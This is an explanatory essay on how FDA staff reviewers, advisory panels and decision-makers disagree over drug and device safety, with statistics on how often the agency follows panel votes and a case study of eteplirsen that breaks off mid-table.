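# When internal technical reviewers and external advisory committees disagree on safety

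## Who reviews, who advises and who decides

Regulators of drugs, medical devices and chemicals get scientific advice from two groups. Career scientists inside the agency (the staff) review the evidence on a product or hazard and write an assessment. Outside experts (the panel, or advisory committee) read a shorter version of the evidence, discuss it, usually in public, and then vote or write a report. The two groups sometimes reach opposite verdicts on whether a product is safe or whether it works. The official who makes the decision can side with the staff, the panel, both or neither. A similar arrangement has begun for advanced AI models, which their developers, outside evaluators and government institutes now all judge.

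The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has detailed rules for most of these steps and publishes a lot about them, so its drug reviews are a good place to start.

### One drug's path through the FDA

A company with a new pill for heart failure sends an application to the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, with the trial data, manufacturing details and a proposed label. The federal regulation *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* (eCFR) gives the agency 180 days to send either an approval letter or a "complete response letter", which refuses approval and lists the application's deficiencies. In practice, reviewers work to goal dates that usually fall later. FDA's *Guidance for Review Staff and Industry* (2005) sets out the order of work: staff decide whether to accept the application for filing, plan and carry out the review, hold an advisory committee meeting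 if there is one, and then act on the application.

The review is divided by discipline. A physician assesses benefit and harm in the trials. A statistician checks the company's analyses and often reruns them. Pharmacologists review dosing and the animal studies, chemists review how the company makes the drug, and other reviewers examine safety or the conduct of the trial sites. A cross-disciplinary team leader pulls their recommendations together. A division director, who runs the group for that disease area, ranks above the team leader, and an office director oversees several divisions.

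If the FDA wants a panel's advice, its staff write a briefing document. The agency gives it to the panel and posts it online alongside a document from the company, normally at least two business days before the meeting. This is usually when the public first learns what the staff think. Some briefing documents come close to stating a conclusion, while others only describe the uncertainties, which can make it hard to tell whether the staff and the panel disagreed.

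At the meeting, the company presents first, then FDA staff, and members of the public speak in an open hearing. The panel questions both sides and then turns to a list of questions from the agency. Some are for discussion only. Others call for a vote, perhaps on whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and members then usually explain their votes one by one. The wording matters a lot because the panel answers only the questions the agency chooses.

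The FDA does not have to ask its advisory committees to vote. Robert Califf, as commissioner, suggested that votes are useful but not necessary at every meeting, according to *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group. The federation interviewed 30 current and former committee members in 2024, and 87% of them gave voting the top score for importance on a five-point scale. Although this is good evidence that members like voting, it is rather weak evidence that votes improve decisions.

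After the advisory committee meets, the application returns to FDA staff. Under an FDA manual for its new-drugs office, the review team circulates an "action package" of all the reviews up to the official who will sign. Under FDA guidance from 2005, the division director either records agreement with the team leader's summary or explains any disagreement in writing, and an office director with signing authority adds a further written review. The U.S. Code (2020) gives the responsible official 90 days from the panel's recommendations to review them and tell the affected parties the final decision, or why there isn't one yet. The official must also document the rationale for the final decision.

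### Who sits on a panel, and why its vote does not bind

The same statute specifies who serves on drug panels. Members must have training and experience in judging drugs and come from a range of fields, and at least two must be specialists in the disease at issue. One member represents consumers, and another represents drug makers with no direct stake in the matter. Full-time federal employees who help administer the drug law cannot vote.

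GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, describes who sits on the committees. Standing members serve terms of up to four years, and the FDA adds temporary members for a single meeting, usually because they know the topic. The charters of the two panels that review opioids provide for 11 core voting members, including the consumer representative. The industry representative has no vote. The statute doesn't reserve a seat for patients, but the FDA usually brings in a patient representative as a temporary member. In April 2025 the commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives wherever the law allows, but the law requires one on drug panels.

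Voting members must disclose their financial interests, and the FDA either excludes a member with a conflict or grants a waiver. GAO counted 2,566 invitations to 107 meetings of the drug centre's non-opioid panels between June 2018 and the end of fiscal year 2024, with 123 exclusions and 51 waivers. It criticised the FDA's lack of openness because the agency had not finished guidance on how it makes these decisions, more than 13 years after Congress required it.

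The panel has no power to decide the outcome. The regulation in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee* (2025) gives the commissioner "sole discretion" over any matter that a panel considers, and the statute describes what panels provide as advice and recommendations. One rationale is that the official is accountable for the decision and has access to the full file, while the panel sees only a summary. Members are frustrated when they hear nothing afterwards. The 90-day rule requires the official to document the reasons for the decision, but not to reply to the panel. In a survey of more than 400 members by the consultancy 3D Communications, 94% wanted the FDA to develop a way of explaining decisions that go against a panel's advice, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm*.

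Whether a panel meets is mostly the FDA's choice. eCFR's *Scope* leaves calling one to the commissioner's discretion. Under a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), anyone may ask for a panel on a prescription drug, and the commissioner may say no. The main limit is that before approving a drug whose active ingredient it has never approved, the FDA must either refer the drug to a panel or summarise in its action letter why it did not. This duty applies only to approvals, so the FDA can refuse such a drug without a panel and without giving a reason for skipping one.

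The FDA has found it easy to give a reason instead of sending a new drug to a panel. The share of newly approved drugs that went to a panel fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from panels on individual drugs, KFF Health News reported in *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Temporary members were already harder to get, and BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* quoted an agency insider who partly blamed a hiring freeze for the "absolute chaos" of a cancer panel in May 2025. Drug panels then stopped for nine months, until a meeting on two cancer drugs on April 30, 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*. By late July a panel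 on cell and gene therapies was voting again, according to *This Week at FDA* from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff.

The FDA has also convened "expert panels", five of them in 2025. Officials told the GAO that these roundtables are not subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the openness law that covers advisory committees. RAPS reported that the scholars Daval and Kesselheim have questioned whether the agency can lawfully use the panels in place of advisory committees. The commissioner had said that the removal of boxed warnings from menopausal hormone therapies was "based on" such a panel.

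### Two conflicts that people confuse

Press coverage often confuses disagreement between a regulator's staff and its advisory panel with a regulator's decision to overrule the panel. When staff and panel disagree, two sets of advisers have read the evidence differently, but no one has made a decision yet. In July 2026, for example, a panel voted against the advice of FDA staff to let specialty pharmacies dispense two peptides, which Semuels (2026), in *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*, called highly unusual. The FDA still had to act on that vote. A regulator overrules its panel only when an official signs a decision that goes against the panel's advice, and this can happen even when staff and panel agreed.

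If each verdict is a plain yes or no, staff, panel and official can line up in four ways, each of which can end in approval or refusal:

- Staff, panel and official all agree, and there is nothing to settle.
- Staff and panel agree and the official goes the other way, overruling both sets of scientists.
- Staff and panel disagree and the official follows the staff, so the regulator departs from its panel with its own reviewers behind it.
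- Staff and panel disagree and the official follows the panel, so the people overruled are the reviewers.

The last case counts as agreement in concordance statistics, which measure how often the final action matches the panel's majority vote. A regulator could therefore repeatedly overrule its own scientists and still have 100% concordance.

Real cases also sometimes fit the scheme badly. A panel's vote may tie, or the staff may disagree among themselves. An official may also approve a drug for fewer patients than the company wanted, partly siding with everyone.

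### How the FDA handles dissent among its own staff

Disagreements among FDA staff are fairly common. In *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration Regarding Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents*, MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020) examined the review packages of all 174 novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015 and found a recorded disagreement in 42, about a quarter. Most of these concerned the terms of approval, such as safety warnings or follow-up studies. In 12 packages, staff disagreed over whether to approve the drug at all, and 11 of those 12 drugs reached the market with a follow-up study requirement or a risk-management programme. Dissent may have led to those conditions, though the study was not designed to show that.

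When the dispute was over approval itself, medical reviewers opposed it in five of six instances, statisticians in three of four, and office directors in none of five. But the study could only use packages for drugs that the FDA had approved, which excluded any case in which reviewers favored approval and the director refused it. The counts therefore don't establish that reviewers are stricter than office directors.

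FDA's *Equal Voice* (2025) sets out the drug centre's procedure for these disputes. Reviewers put their views and supporting evidence in the administrative file whether or not anyone disagrees. The decision-maker shares the planned decision with the team and writes a memorandum explaining how the decision took differing opinions into account. The aim is "alignment", which the centre defines as support for a decision, even from people who would have decided otherwise.

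If that fails, a reviewer can file a signed dispute statement with the manager one level above the decision-maker. Nobody may alter the statement afterwards. It cannot rest on new information, which has to go back to the original decision-maker. The centre counts a new analysis of old data as new information, and this is a real constraint because many arguments about trials are about how to analyse them. The manager rules in writing, and the reviewer can keep appealing up to the director of the centre.

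Urgent and serious cases can take a direct route. The centre's ombudsman has five business days to screen the request. An ad hoc panel, with one member from a list that the dissenter may supply, then has up to 35 business days to make a recommendation, and the director decides within five more. Whoever rules on an appeal should also sign the underlying decision. As a result, someone senior who did not do the primary review tends to sign the decision on a bitterly contested drug.

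An agency-wide procedure (FDA, 2009, last amended in 2021) covers appeals beyond the centre. A dissenter has 10 days from the centre's written opinion to appeal. A board under the agency's chief scientist should finish its review by day 60, and the commissioner rules by day 90. The board checks whether the centre followed its own process, considered all the relevant evidence and gave the dissenter a hearing, but it does not set out to rule on who was right about the science. If the centre met these requirements, its decision stands; otherwise, the commissioner can send the matter back.

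The review continues during an appeal. The centre's director can postpone a decision only if the appeal raises substantial questions about a significant public health risk and the delay would not harm public health. So a dissenting reviewer has a good chance of getting an objection on the record but much less chance of stopping an approval. The Federation of American Scientists wants the FDA to make the procedure's optional "best practices" mandatory and to name impartial outside parties who could advise on hard cases. The FDA's biologics centre has its own version of the procedure, which lets staff ask for faster handling when the threat to public health is immediate. Companies appeal through a separate process, which the FDA calls formal dispute resolution.

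### What becomes public

The U.S. Code requires the FDA to publish the action package within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. The package must include a summary review that notes disagreements within the team, describes how the team resolved them, and explains any refusal to concur. A division or office director who disagrees with that summary has to add a separate review. The FDA is not similarly required to publish its reviews of a drug it turns down. Since 2025 it has released many of its refusal letters, but these give the agency's position without showing who within the agency argued for what.

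For years, the published package contained a separate document from each discipline, so outsiders could read the statistician's objections in the statistician's own words. The FDA has since adopted a single Integrated Review, which replaced both these separate documents and a format that put the disciplines' sections side by side in one document. Its executive summary gives the agency's conclusions and describes differences of scientific opinion. The FDA's template also includes a longer interdisciplinary assessment that covers disagreements among the reviewers. The format became mandatory in October 2023 for new molecules and original biologics, except in oncology, where reviewers may choose an alternative.

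The agency argues that the change makes reviews more readable, with less repetition and more attention to the issues that decided the outcome. FDA Law Blog's *CDER Wants YOU to Tell It How to Improve the Integrated Review*, from a law firm that uses these documents constantly, accepts the appeal of a single package but complains that it shares much less of each review. MacGregor and colleagues went further and asked whether the FDA would keep publishing internal disagreements as the law requires. The worry seems reasonable. The statute covers documents the agency has generated, so if a discipline no longer writes its own review, there is less to publish. When the team that overruled a dissent also summarizes it, the summary can be accurate and still leave out the part that would have persuaded someone.

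### Accelerated approval

Ordinary approval requires substantial evidence that a drug helps patients. Since 1992 the FDA has also had a faster route, called accelerated approval, for drugs that treat serious illnesses with poor existing treatments. It lets a company rely on a measure that is only reasonably likely to predict benefit, such as tumour shrinkage instead of longer survival. The company must still run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails or never happens. Since the end of 2022 the agency has also been able to require that the trial be under way before it approves the drug.

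Under accelerated approval, an official can accept a panel's vote that the trials do not show patients getting better and still approve the treatment, because the legal test is whether a laboratory or imaging measure makes benefit reasonably likely. The Federation of American Scientists cites two such approvals. Leadership approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab over the panel's objections and Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, over those of scientific staff.

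### Devices, chemicals and Europe

The FDA's device centre has its own panels, one per medical specialty. They mostly see high-risk or novel devices, since most devices reach the market through a quicker route based on similarity to an existing product. Panels usually vote separately on whether a device is safe, whether it is effective and whether its benefits outweigh its risks, so a panel can vote yes on safety and no on the other two questions. Support can also come with limits. Kelly (2026), in *Grail multicancer detection test wins FDA advisers’ backing*, reported that panel members who supported a blood test for many cancers at once did not want it to replace the screening that guidelines recommend. The device centre also has its own procedure for disagreements among reviewers, which follows the agency-wide one.

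At the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), advisory panels mostly review the agency's science and rarely a single product. The Science Advisory Board reviews assessments across the agency's work, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee advises on air-quality standards, and a Scientific Advisory Panel reviews questions about pesticides. Staff draft an assessment and send written questions to the panel, which answers in a report, often with dissenting comments from individual members. Panels rarely take a yes-or-no vote, so people can disagree about whether the EPA followed their advice. The EPA's administrator or a delegate makes the decision. On air standards, the law requires the agency to explain any important departure from the clean air committee's advice.

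The European Medicines Agency combines the staff and panel roles in one committee, the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use. Each EU country nominates a member, generally from its national drug regulator. Two members lead the assessment of a new drug, supported by teams of assessors, and the committee can consult outside specialists. The committee adopts its opinion by consensus if possible and otherwise by majority. Members in the minority can attach a divergent position with their names and reasons, which the agency publishes. The European Commission issues the binding decision and nearly always follows the opinion. Much of the disagreement that would occur between agency staff and an advisory panel in the United States therefore occurs between a majority and a minority within one committee.

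AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, misbehaviour and weak safeguards. Their scientists do work similar to that of FDA reviewers, but neither institute has the FDA's power to keep a product off the market.

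## How often regulators follow their advisory panels

In the larger studies, the FDA's final action matched its panel's majority vote 78% to 88% of the time. Nearly all of this research is about the FDA, because EPA panels rarely vote and agreement with their written reports is much harder to count.

These studies compare the panel's vote with the FDA's final action. None records what the staff recommended, so they can't show how often the FDA sides with the panel when the panel and staff disagree. They do show reasonably well how often the FDA departs from a panel, although the rate depends on when the researchers checked.

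### The main counts

In the broadest count, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) classified 376 FDA advisory committee meetings that had a vote, across product types, from 2008 through 2015. The FDA's final action went against the panel in 22% of them. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, divides these disagreements into 62 in which the FDA was stricter than the panel and 21 in which it was more lenient. "Stricter" usually meant that the panel had supported a new product and the FDA had not approved it within a year.

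How often the FDA departed from its panels' advice varied a lot with the subject of the vote. By Brennan's figures, it did so in 56 of 271 votes on new products (21%), 14 of 78 votes on new uses for existing products (18%) and 13 of 27 votes on safety actions, such as a new warning or a withdrawal (48%). In 12 of those 13 safety cases, the panel wanted the FDA to act, and the agency had not done so a year later. Departures were also more common when the panel was divided. Zhang and colleagues found no link between departures and media coverage, statements by public speakers or members' conflicts of interest.

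Each meeting had to be reduced to a single yes or no. Zhang told Brennan that this misses some of what happens in the room, such as when members express hesitation about their own votes.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers only drug panels, but over a longer period. From 409 meetings between 2010 and 2021, it includes 298 votes, excluding ties, votes replaced by a later panel vote, and meetings with no vote on a relevant action. The FDA's action matched 262 of the 298 votes (88%). The rate was almost the same for new drugs (88%), additional uses (89%) and safety actions (23 of 26, or 88%).

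That last figure seems inconsistent with the 48% departure rate that Zhang and colleagues found for safety votes. Much of the gap is probably due to the difference in follow-up time. Zhang and colleagues counted only what the FDA did within a year of a safety recommendation, whereas Daval and colleagues counted anything it had done by the end of November 2022.

Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* that the FDA followed 75 of 88 drug-panel votes within 12 months, or 85%. They counted three tied votes as departures; without the ties, the figure is 75 of 85, or 88%. They focused mainly on temporary members, who made up half of all voters. The majority of temporary members matched the FDA's action in 77 of the 88 meetings, compared with 71 for permanent members, a difference that could be due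 to chance.

Regulators follow some panels much less often than others. *Differential acceptance rates analysis*, a research paper from Eastern Michigan University, put the average rate for drug panels at 86% between 2008 and 2017, ranging from 67% for the panel on bone, reproductive and urologic drugs to 100% for the arthritis panel. I would not read much into the extremes.

Some panels may vote only a few times a year, so one or two decisions can greatly change the rate at which regulators follow their advice. In the data from Daval and colleagues, the FDA followed the nonprescription drugs panel in 3 of 7 cases, while it followed each of the ten busiest panels at least 78% of the time.

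### Why the studies disagree about direction

Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was stricter than the panel in three quarters of its departures from panel advice. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of this literature by Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), reports a similar result from McCormack (2018), who studied drug panels from 2010 to 2015. In 81% of the disagreements McCormack found, the FDA had not approved a product that the panel supported. Daval and colleagues found the reverse. The FDA was more lenient than the panel in 26 of the 36 departures they counted, and 20 of those were approvals of new drugs after a no vote.

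The main reason is when the researchers checked the outcome. Daval and colleagues did so twice for new drugs, once a year after each vote and once on November 30, 2022:

| Panel's vote | Approved within one year | Not approved within one year | Approved by November 2022 | Not approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 127 | 22 | 142 | 5 |
| No | 8 | 58 | 20 | 40 |

After one year, the FDA had approved 85% of the drugs that panels favoured and held back 88% of those they opposed. In 22 of the 30 cases (73%) where the FDA departed from a panel's advice, it was stricter than the panel, almost exactly the proportion that Zhang and colleagues found. By November 2022, the FDA had approved 97% of the favoured drugs and was holding back only 67% of the opposed ones, and it was more lenient than the panel in 20 of the 25 cases where they differed.

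This reversal is close to inevitable. Approvals accumulate and the FDA rarely undoes them, so almost all the movement is from "not approved" to "approved". Each late approval turns a departure into a match if the panel voted yes, and a match into a departure if it voted no. The longer the follow-up, the more lenient the FDA looks. (The totals in the table fall from 215 to 207 because Daval and colleagues dropped eight votes from the later count when a panel had voted on the same drug again. In six of these pairs, the panel moved from no to yes. The FDA approved all eight drugs after the second vote.)

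A late approval after a no vote often doesn't mean that the FDA overruled its panel. The median time from vote to approval was 700 days after a no vote and 74 days after a yes vote, and a company can produce a lot of new evidence in two years. The panel might well have changed its mind too, but the FDA usually didn't consult it again.

A yes-or-no count also groups together different kinds of cases. One panel voted to defer a new breast cancer use of pembrolizumab until trial results were available, and the FDA approved that use after the results came in. Panels also advised waiting for trial results on two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before the results arrived, against the panels' advice.

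A one-year limit is better for judging whether the FDA overrules its advisers, because the evidence is then closest to what the panel saw. But one-year figures can make a delay look like a refusal. Zhang and colleagues counted 48 new products as held back despite the panel's support, and the FDA later approved 29 of them.

The three-quarters figure also overstates the FDA's caution. Panels vote yes much more often than no, so the agency has more chances to be stricter than to be more lenient. According to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019), the FDA was stricter after 23% of favourable votes in the data from Zhang and colleagues. That implies about 270 favourable votes and a little over 100 unfavourable ones, so the 21 lenient departures followed about 20% of unfavourable votes. The FDA was therefore about as likely to go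 against a favourable vote as an unfavourable one.

Slowness may describe the FDA's departures from panel advice better than caution does. When the agency departed from a panel that supported a new product, it usually held the product back, and when it departed from a panel that wanted a safety action, it usually left the product alone. In both situations, it had not done what its advisers urged within a year. Delay is the careful choice for a new product but the riskier one for a safety warning.

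### Correcting for chance

Some of this agreement would happen by luck. Panels vote yes on most drugs, and the FDA approves most of the drugs that panels see, so the two would often match even if neither paid any attention to the other. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect from two judges who decide independently but say yes as often as these two do, then

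$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

In the one-year table, the FDA matched the panel on 127 + 58 = 185 of 215 drugs, so $p_o$ is 0.86. Panels voted yes on 149 of the 215 (69.3%) and the FDA approved 135 (62.8%). If the two decided independently at those rates, they would both say yes 0.693 × 0.628 = 43.5% of the time and both say no 0.307 × 0.372 = 11.4% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.55. Kappa is then (0.860 − 0.549) / (1 − 0.549), or about 0.69, which means their agreement was about 69% of the way from chance to perfect. This is strong agreement, but less impressive than the 86% match rate alone would suggest.

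The same calculation for November 2022 gives 88% observed agreement, 62% expected and a kappa of 0.68. The small rise in raw agreement disappears after correcting for chance, because by then the FDA had approved so many of the drugs that chance agreement was more likely. A panel that voted yes on everything would have matched the FDA on 78% of drugs by that date, with a kappa of zero.

Tibau, Ocana and colleagues (2016) found closer agreement on the FDA's cancer drugs panel. In 82 meetings from 2000 through 2014, the FDA approved all 41 drugs that the panel backed and 7 of the 41 that it did not (kappa 0.83). The 41 without backing seem to include three meetings at which the panel voted on other matters, such as trial design, but excluding these would barely change the result. Because the panel voted yes half the time, the agreement expected by chance was 50%, so the observed 91% means more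 than it would for a panel that nearly always votes yes.

*PMA Advisory Panels* (Gibbs and Gibbs, 2019) covers 89 meetings of FDA device panels held between 2005 and 2016 on premarket approval, the route to market for the riskiest devices. Until mid-2010, panels took one vote on approval, and the FDA approved 26 of 37 devices. Panels then switched to the three separate votes they use today, and the FDA approved 48 of 52. When the agency approves 92% of devices, a panel that tends to vote yes will usually agree with it.

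Gibbs and Gibbs did not calculate concordance, and it isn't obvious how to do so with three ballots per device. A majority voted no on about a fifth of the 156 ballots, yet the FDA eventually approved most of the devices that lost at least one. Some were not approved directly, and Gibbs, Gibbs and Cato (2019) note in *PMA Panel Votes* that the FDA might require a new study first. One of the four unapproved devices had won all three ballots unanimously, but its maker then went out of business. Gibbs and Gibbs inferred from the high approval rate that the FDA mostly sends devices to a panel only after they have met a fairly high standard.

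### Whether the vote changes the decision

The panel and the FDA look at the same trials, and a drug that clearly works will tend to persuade both, so their agreement doesn't show that the FDA approves drugs because panels vote for them. Daval and colleagues suggest that the high agreement could arise because the panel persuades the FDA, because the panel correctly predicts what the FDA was already going to do, or because the FDA arranges the meeting to favour the decision it wants. Forrest and colleagues add that if the FDA is selective about when to call a panel, part of the agreement is an artefact of that choice.

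If the staff and the panel agreed on 88 of 100 drugs, and the official always followed the staff's recommendation, concordance would be 88%, the same as in the study by Daval and colleagues, even though the panel had no influence on any decision. Only the 12 drugs on which staff and panel disagreed could show whose view carried more weight, and comparing panel votes with final actions can't identify those 12.

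Forrest and colleagues identified only one study that set out to estimate the influence of panel votes, Lavertu and Weimer's *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs* (2011). It used FDA drug and device decisions from 1997 to 2006 to estimate how the share of members voting for approval related to the chance of approval and to the time the FDA took after the meeting. A concordance study would instead treat 13–0 and 7–6 votes as the same yes. The analysis also included factors such as a drug's novelty, media attention, the presence of interest groups and the presidential administration.

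A higher share of yes votes made drug approval more likely and brought faster approval for both drugs and devices. The FDA treated the advice the same way whichever party held the White House. Lavertu and Weimer also studied when the FDA consults a panel, since it doesn't choose these cases at random. It tended to ask for advice when a drug was new, the politics were difficult or it was short of capacity. However, they could examine this choice only for applications that the FDA later approved.

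This is better evidence of influence than a match rate, but it is still far from proof. Strong trial results lead to more yes votes and also make the FDA more willing to approve and to do so quickly. Unless a model measures the strength of the evidence about as well as the FDA's own reviewers do, some of the effect it attributes to the vote will actually come from the data. Forrest and colleagues found that few of the 15 studies in their review considered the clinical evidence at all.

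The device data have the same weakness. Gibbs and Gibbs found that approval came faster after stronger votes. In their fitted lines, a unanimous vote on effectiveness or on the benefit-risk balance was associated with a wait just over 200 days shorter than an evenly split vote. But the effectiveness vote explained only about 17% of the variation in waiting times, and the benefit-risk vote about 11%. Gibbs, Gibbs and Cato think it is impossible to know whether the vote itself sped up the FDA or a narrow vote reflected more troublesome data.

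A more convincing test would need a factor that shifts the vote without changing the evidence, such as chance differences in who sits on the panel. Such a factor is hard to find at the FDA because the agency selects the temporary members who cast about half the votes.

### The missing column for the staff's view

The obvious next step is to record the staff's recommendation alongside the panel's vote and the final action. Tibau and colleagues came close by reading the meeting transcripts and coding trial features, members' financial conflicts, votes and approvals. But their results compare the panel only with the FDA's final action and don't include what the staff had recommended. The counts by Zhang, Daval and Chaudhry and their colleagues have the same limitation.

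There is no good figure for how often the panel or the staff prevails when they disagree. Classifying the staff's views would take a lot of work, because some briefing documents reach no conclusion and the FDA needn't publish its reviews of refused drugs. Panel members also read the staff's view before they vote, so when they agree with it they may partly be repeating it.

### When staff disagree with each other

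The best counts of staff opinion concern disputes inside the agency. MacGregor and colleagues studied 174 approval packages and found disagreements in 42. Those 42 contained 155 instances of disagreement, counting each party to a dispute separately. Only 18 were between reviewers in the same discipline. The other 137 crossed disciplines, as when a statistician disagrees with a physician, or involved agency leadership.

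MacGregor and colleagues didn't check whether a panel had discussed the drugs in their study. Daval and colleagues covered panel votes in the same years, 2011 to 2015, so matching the two datasets could show whether the FDA departs from panels more often when its staff disagree.

In *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions*, Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues (2023) tracked the same 174 drugs after approval, counting new or stronger label warnings, FDA safety communications and withdrawals for safety reasons. The FDA took at least one later safety action on 38.1% of the disputed drugs and 62.1% of the undisputed ones, a relative risk of 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.92). One would expect the opposite if dissenting reviewers were picking up dangers that their managers had missed.

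Eadie and colleagues suggest that the disagreement itself did some good by leading the FDA to take precautions at approval that it would otherwise have had to take later. Their data give this some support. About 48% of the disputed drugs carried a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, from the day of approval, compared with 31% of the others. Consistent with this, 11 drugs reached the market with a follow-up study or risk-management programme after a dispute over approval.

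These numbers have other possible explanations. A drug that starts with a boxed warning has less room for a stronger one, so it could have fewer later safety actions even if it harmed just as many patients. The FDA also receives fewer reports to act on for drugs that doctors prescribe less often. And many of the disputes had little to do with danger. In 15 packages, staff disagreed about matters such as label wording.

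The more serious limit is that this study, like the one by MacGregor and colleagues, includes only drugs the FDA approved. For the disputed drugs in the sample, the FDA thought it could answer the objections or manage them with a warning, so these drugs may well be safer than the ones it turned down. The results are therefore modest evidence that dissent improves the terms of an approval, but they can't show how often a dissenting reviewer was right to oppose one.

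### Fewer meetings, and the departures of 2025

Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug-panel meetings in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. Meetings about the first approval of a drug fell from 26 in 2012 to 8 in 2021. Most drugs approved after a panel review had the panel's support. RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval* reports an earlier study, also by Daval and colleagues, which found that panels had reviewed 114 of 482 newly approved drugs and voted against only 10, including eteplirsen in 2016 and aducanumab in 2021. The later study counted 20 approvals after a no vote, including new versions of older medicines, such as a form of hydrocodone.

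The number of advisory committee meetings across the FDA recovered from 29 in 2023 to 38 in 2024, then fell to 14 in 2025, according to STAT's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (2026). In an analysis for STAT, public policy professor Genevieve Kanter found that drug meetings fell 72% in 2025.

The FDA departed from its drug panels more often in 2025. The investment bank Jefferies counted seven votes that year, and BioSpace reported that the agency went against three of them (43%), compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. The FDA approved UroGen's bladder cancer drug Zusduri and GSK's multiple myeloma drug Blenrep after negative votes, and it rejected SI-6603, Seikagaku's injection for herniated discs, after a positive one. It followed its panel on Rexulti for post-traumatic stress disorder, rejecting the application in September after members voted 10–1 that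 the companies hadn't shown the drug to work.

Seven votes are too few to establish a new pattern. If the true rate of departures had stayed at 16% and the votes were independent, three or more departures in seven would happen about 9% of the time. At the 22% rate that Zhang and colleagues found, the chance would be about 18%. The count is suggestive, and the FDA's open dislike of panels on individual drugs that year makes a real change more plausible, but chance alone could easily explain it.

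The shrinking number of meetings also makes the rate harder to interpret. If the FDA reserves panels for its hardest cases, more votes will be close, and the agency departs from divided panels more often. Concordance would then fall even if officials gave panels as much weight as before. If the FDA instead called panels mainly when it expected their support, concordance would rise, again without any change in that weight. A 2026 meeting on deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy, looks like one of the hard cases. According to FDA Law Blog's *The FDA AdComm Reboot*, panel members worried that the result's statistical significance depended on how the analysis treated data from a few patients.

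For devices, the votes these counts rely on may be disappearing altogether. Jeff Shuren, then head of the device centre, acknowledged that the agency was steering its device panels away from votes on approval, according to BioWorld's *FDA's Shuren says agency decidedly moving away from up or down vote* (2023). Drug panels resumed only at the end of April 2026, so a count with the usual one-year follow-up can't include any of the new votes until spring 2027.

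## Eteplirsen and aducanumab: approval against the panel's vote

Two of the FDA's best-known departures from a panel's advice involved the same panel, its advisory committee on drugs for the nervous system. The agency approved eteplirsen for a fatal muscle disease in 2016 and aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease in 2021, both after most members had voted no. The two approvals would look the same in a count of how often the FDA follows its panels' advice, but its staff were united against eteplirsen and divided over aducanumab. The FDA published enough of the internal debate to show what each side thought.

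### Eteplirsen and the dystrophin data

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that affects about 1 in 3,600 boys. Their muscle cells make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle from the strain of use, so fat and scar tissue gradually replace the muscle. They lose physical function in childhood and adolescence and die early, usually of lung or heart failure.

Sarepta Therapeutics designed eteplirsen to make cells skip exon 51, a stretch of the dystrophin gene's message, so that they produce a shortened but partly working protein. People with Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease than Duchenne, make a similar protein. Ellis Unger, who headed the FDA office that would normally have made the approval decision, wrote in *Agency Scientific Dispute* (2016) that about 13% of Duchenne patients have mutations the drug could address.

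The main trial had 12 boys. For 24 weeks, four received a lower dose of eteplirsen, four a higher dose and four a placebo, then all 12 received eteplirsen for more than four years. The trial missed its main clinical goal, a difference in how far the boys could walk in six minutes, and its extension missed the same goal at 48 weeks. Sarepta reported a benefit on the walking test only in a later recalculation that left out two treated boys, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*. The maker of an earlier drug for the same disease had run three randomised trials with 290 patients in total, and the FDA had turned that drug down.

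Without a clinical result, the case for the drug rested on dystrophin. Luciana Borio, then the FDA's acting chief scientist, reviewed the dispute in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (2016). She recounted that a 2013 journal article on the 12 boys reported a large increase in dystrophin, and that a Sarepta press release raised families' hopes. FDA inspectors then found serious problems with the laboratory work. Three pathologists re-read the stored images without knowing which samples were which, and found an increase only in the lower-dose group. Both sides of the later dispute agreed that the original findings were misleading.

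Sarepta improved its methods with the FDA's help and took new biopsies. One test, the Western blot, measures how much dystrophin a sample contains. The other stains thin slices of muscle to count the fibres that contain any dystrophin.

| Measurement | Treated boys | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of dystrophin at week 180 of the first trial | 11 | 0.93% of normal on average | Only two boys had usable samples from before and after treatment |
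| Fibres containing any dystrophin at week 180 | 11 | 17.4%, against 1.1% in untreated samples | Same samples, and a fibre with a trace counts as much as a full one |
| Rise in dystrophin over 48 weeks in a later trial, Study 301 | 12 | 0.22 to 0.32 percentage points of normal | Sound method, but a very small rise |

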